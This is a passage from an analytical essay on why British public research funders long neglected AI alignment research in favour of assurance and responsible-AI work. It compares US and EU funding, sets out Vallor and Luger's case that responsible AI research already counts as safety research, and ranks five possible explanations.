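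The United States nevertheless funded much the same things. In 2017 the defence research agency DARPA started a programme called Assured Autonomy, on how to provide continuing evidence that vehicles and other machines that learn are safe. In 2019 the National Science Foundation, the main public funder of American university research, and Amazon promised $10 million each for research on fairness in AI. The Foundation's programme on safe learning systems, the nearest thing to American public funding for alignment, began only in 2023.

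The European Union also used the language of trust. An expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in April 2019, six months before UKRI announced the TAS programme.

These examples are not a full comparison of budgets, and nobody seems to have published one. American funders may also have supported alignment through general grants, as UKRI did with Griffin's studentship. Still, the similarity makes it unlikely that GM crops or EPSRC's procedures were the main cause. Researchers and officials in all these places were considering the same technology, and most of them thought general AI was a long way off. They also shared an interest in growth, so the comparison does not help to show how much each of these views influenced funding.

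Britain's reliance on universities for research may have affected how the change came about. Chalmers, citing a government-commissioned review, writes that Britain has put 80 per cent of its non-business research and development through universities, compared with 40 to 60 per cent in many similar countries. Britain had few public laboratories, so ministers who wanted a research team quickly in 2023 had to build one inside a department. But the reliance on universities probably doesn't explain why Britain had neglected alignment research until then, since America had public laboratories and hadn't funded much of it either.

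### Whether it was the right research all along

Some researchers deny that AI safety research was neglected. Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, who ran the arts and humanities programme, argued shortly before the Bletchley summit that research on responsible AI was already research on AI safety. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, they listed Responsible AI UK, TAS and their own programme among the efforts making AI safe. They thought the new taskforce was repeating an old mistake by relying too heavily on technical experts.

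Their examples come from other technologies. Engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average man, and women died in crashes at higher rates. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen, were less accurate on darker skin, and during the Covid-19 pandemic they failed to detect dangerously low levels in some patients. In both cases the device had passed its tests, but the test designers had not thought about everyone who would depend on it.

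The arithmetic of testing supports them. Suppose that only 30 of the 3,000 pedestrians in the grocery robot's clean trials used wheelchairs. The overall limit on its miss rate is still 1 in 1,000, but for wheelchair users alone the trials show only that it misses fewer than

3 ÷ 30 = 1 in 10.

An engineer can easily do this calculation, but someone first has to think to ask about wheelchair users. Vallor and Luger argue that a team of engineers may not include anyone who would.

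They also asked whose values and intentions an advanced system should follow, a question that technical alignment research cannot settle, and objected that "many human beings aren't safe from AI now". The University of Southampton's *£12million for UK projects to address challenge of rapid AI advances* (2024) gives a similar reason for Responsible AI UK's choice of projects, which were to address problems that "already exist or are emerging". BRAID's *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, a study of the field by Vallor and Luger's programme, concludes that narrowly technical approaches "do not work".

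Other academics were blunter. Chalmers reports that Joanna Bryson called AI safety "transhumanist nonsense" and that Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor, called the government's discussion of general AI "appalling". Chalmers complains that such critics dismissed the whole field without addressing its arguments. The complaint does not apply to Vallor and Luger, who accepted that the government needed a great deal of technical expertise.

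Their case is convincing as a defence of assurance and ethics. Cars, hospital software and automated decisions affected far more people in 2019 than any system that could resist control, and good research on them was worth paying for. Assurance has also proved useful for more advanced AI, since ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme relies on formal verification. At the February 2023 hearing, Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist, recommended aircraft software testing as a model for AI systems, though he did not expect every system to meet that standard.

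The argument for drawing on many kinds of expertise is much less convincing as a defence of spending almost nothing on alignment, because it also supports including people who study how a system might come to pursue the wrong goal. A tenth of the £59 million would have paid for about 59 doctoral students at £100,000 each and left £53 million for everything else. People could think this a reasonable precaution without believing that general AI was close, since Cotton-Barratt had argued for it in 2016 based on a 10 per cent chance.

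The two sides may also be closer than their rhetoric suggests. The University of York's doctoral centre grew out of work on safety cases for machinery, yet the university lists a May 2026 lecture titled "Existential Risk as an Ethical Problem", by staff member T. Stoneham, among the centre's activities.

### How well each explanation holds up

Of the five causes, the belief that general AI was remote has the most evidence behind it. It is the only one that clearly changed shortly before the spending did. It also fits what advisers told MPs in 2016, what ministers wrote in 2021 about focusing first on existing systems, and similar choices by American funders. But the evidence from timing rests on a single episode in 2023, when the technology, public attention and the prime minister's ambitions all changed within a few months. Ministers may have acted partly because a summit on AI safety gave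 Britain a leading role.

The wish for economic growth ranks second as an explanation. It explains better than remoteness does why assurance attracted tens of millions of pounds, and why funders described even ethics as a help to industry. It does not explain why governments with the same wish for growth ignored long-term risk in 2021 and funded it in 2023. The two causes probably worked together, with growth giving funders a reason to pay for assurance and ethics, and remoteness leaving few influential people asking for anything else.

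Existing strengths rank third because they explain the methods British researchers used, but not why public funders passed over the long-term risk groups at Oxford and Cambridge. Academic choice ranks fourth because, although the same people recur, UKRI's second attempt to fund research on responsibility shows that officials could insist on a subject when they wanted it. Public trust ranks last as a separate cause. It influenced responsible innovation and the design of TAS, but the United States funded similar research without a comparable dispute over GM crops.

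Two pairs of explanations are very hard to tell apart. The first pair is trust and growth. Funders usually wanted public trust because it would help people adopt AI, so the same documents support both explanations. The second pair is existing strengths and academic choice. Under either one, established researchers would get the money, whether because their proposals were better or because people like them set the terms.

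Records of rejected proposals would help show whether academic choice or the small size of the field mattered more. If alignment researchers applied to EPSRC in the 2010s and reviewers turned down good bids as too speculative, academic choice would be the more important explanation. The size of the field would matter more if hardly anyone applied. UKRI could publish the number of such applications, perhaps with anonymous extracts from the reviews, without identifying the applicants.
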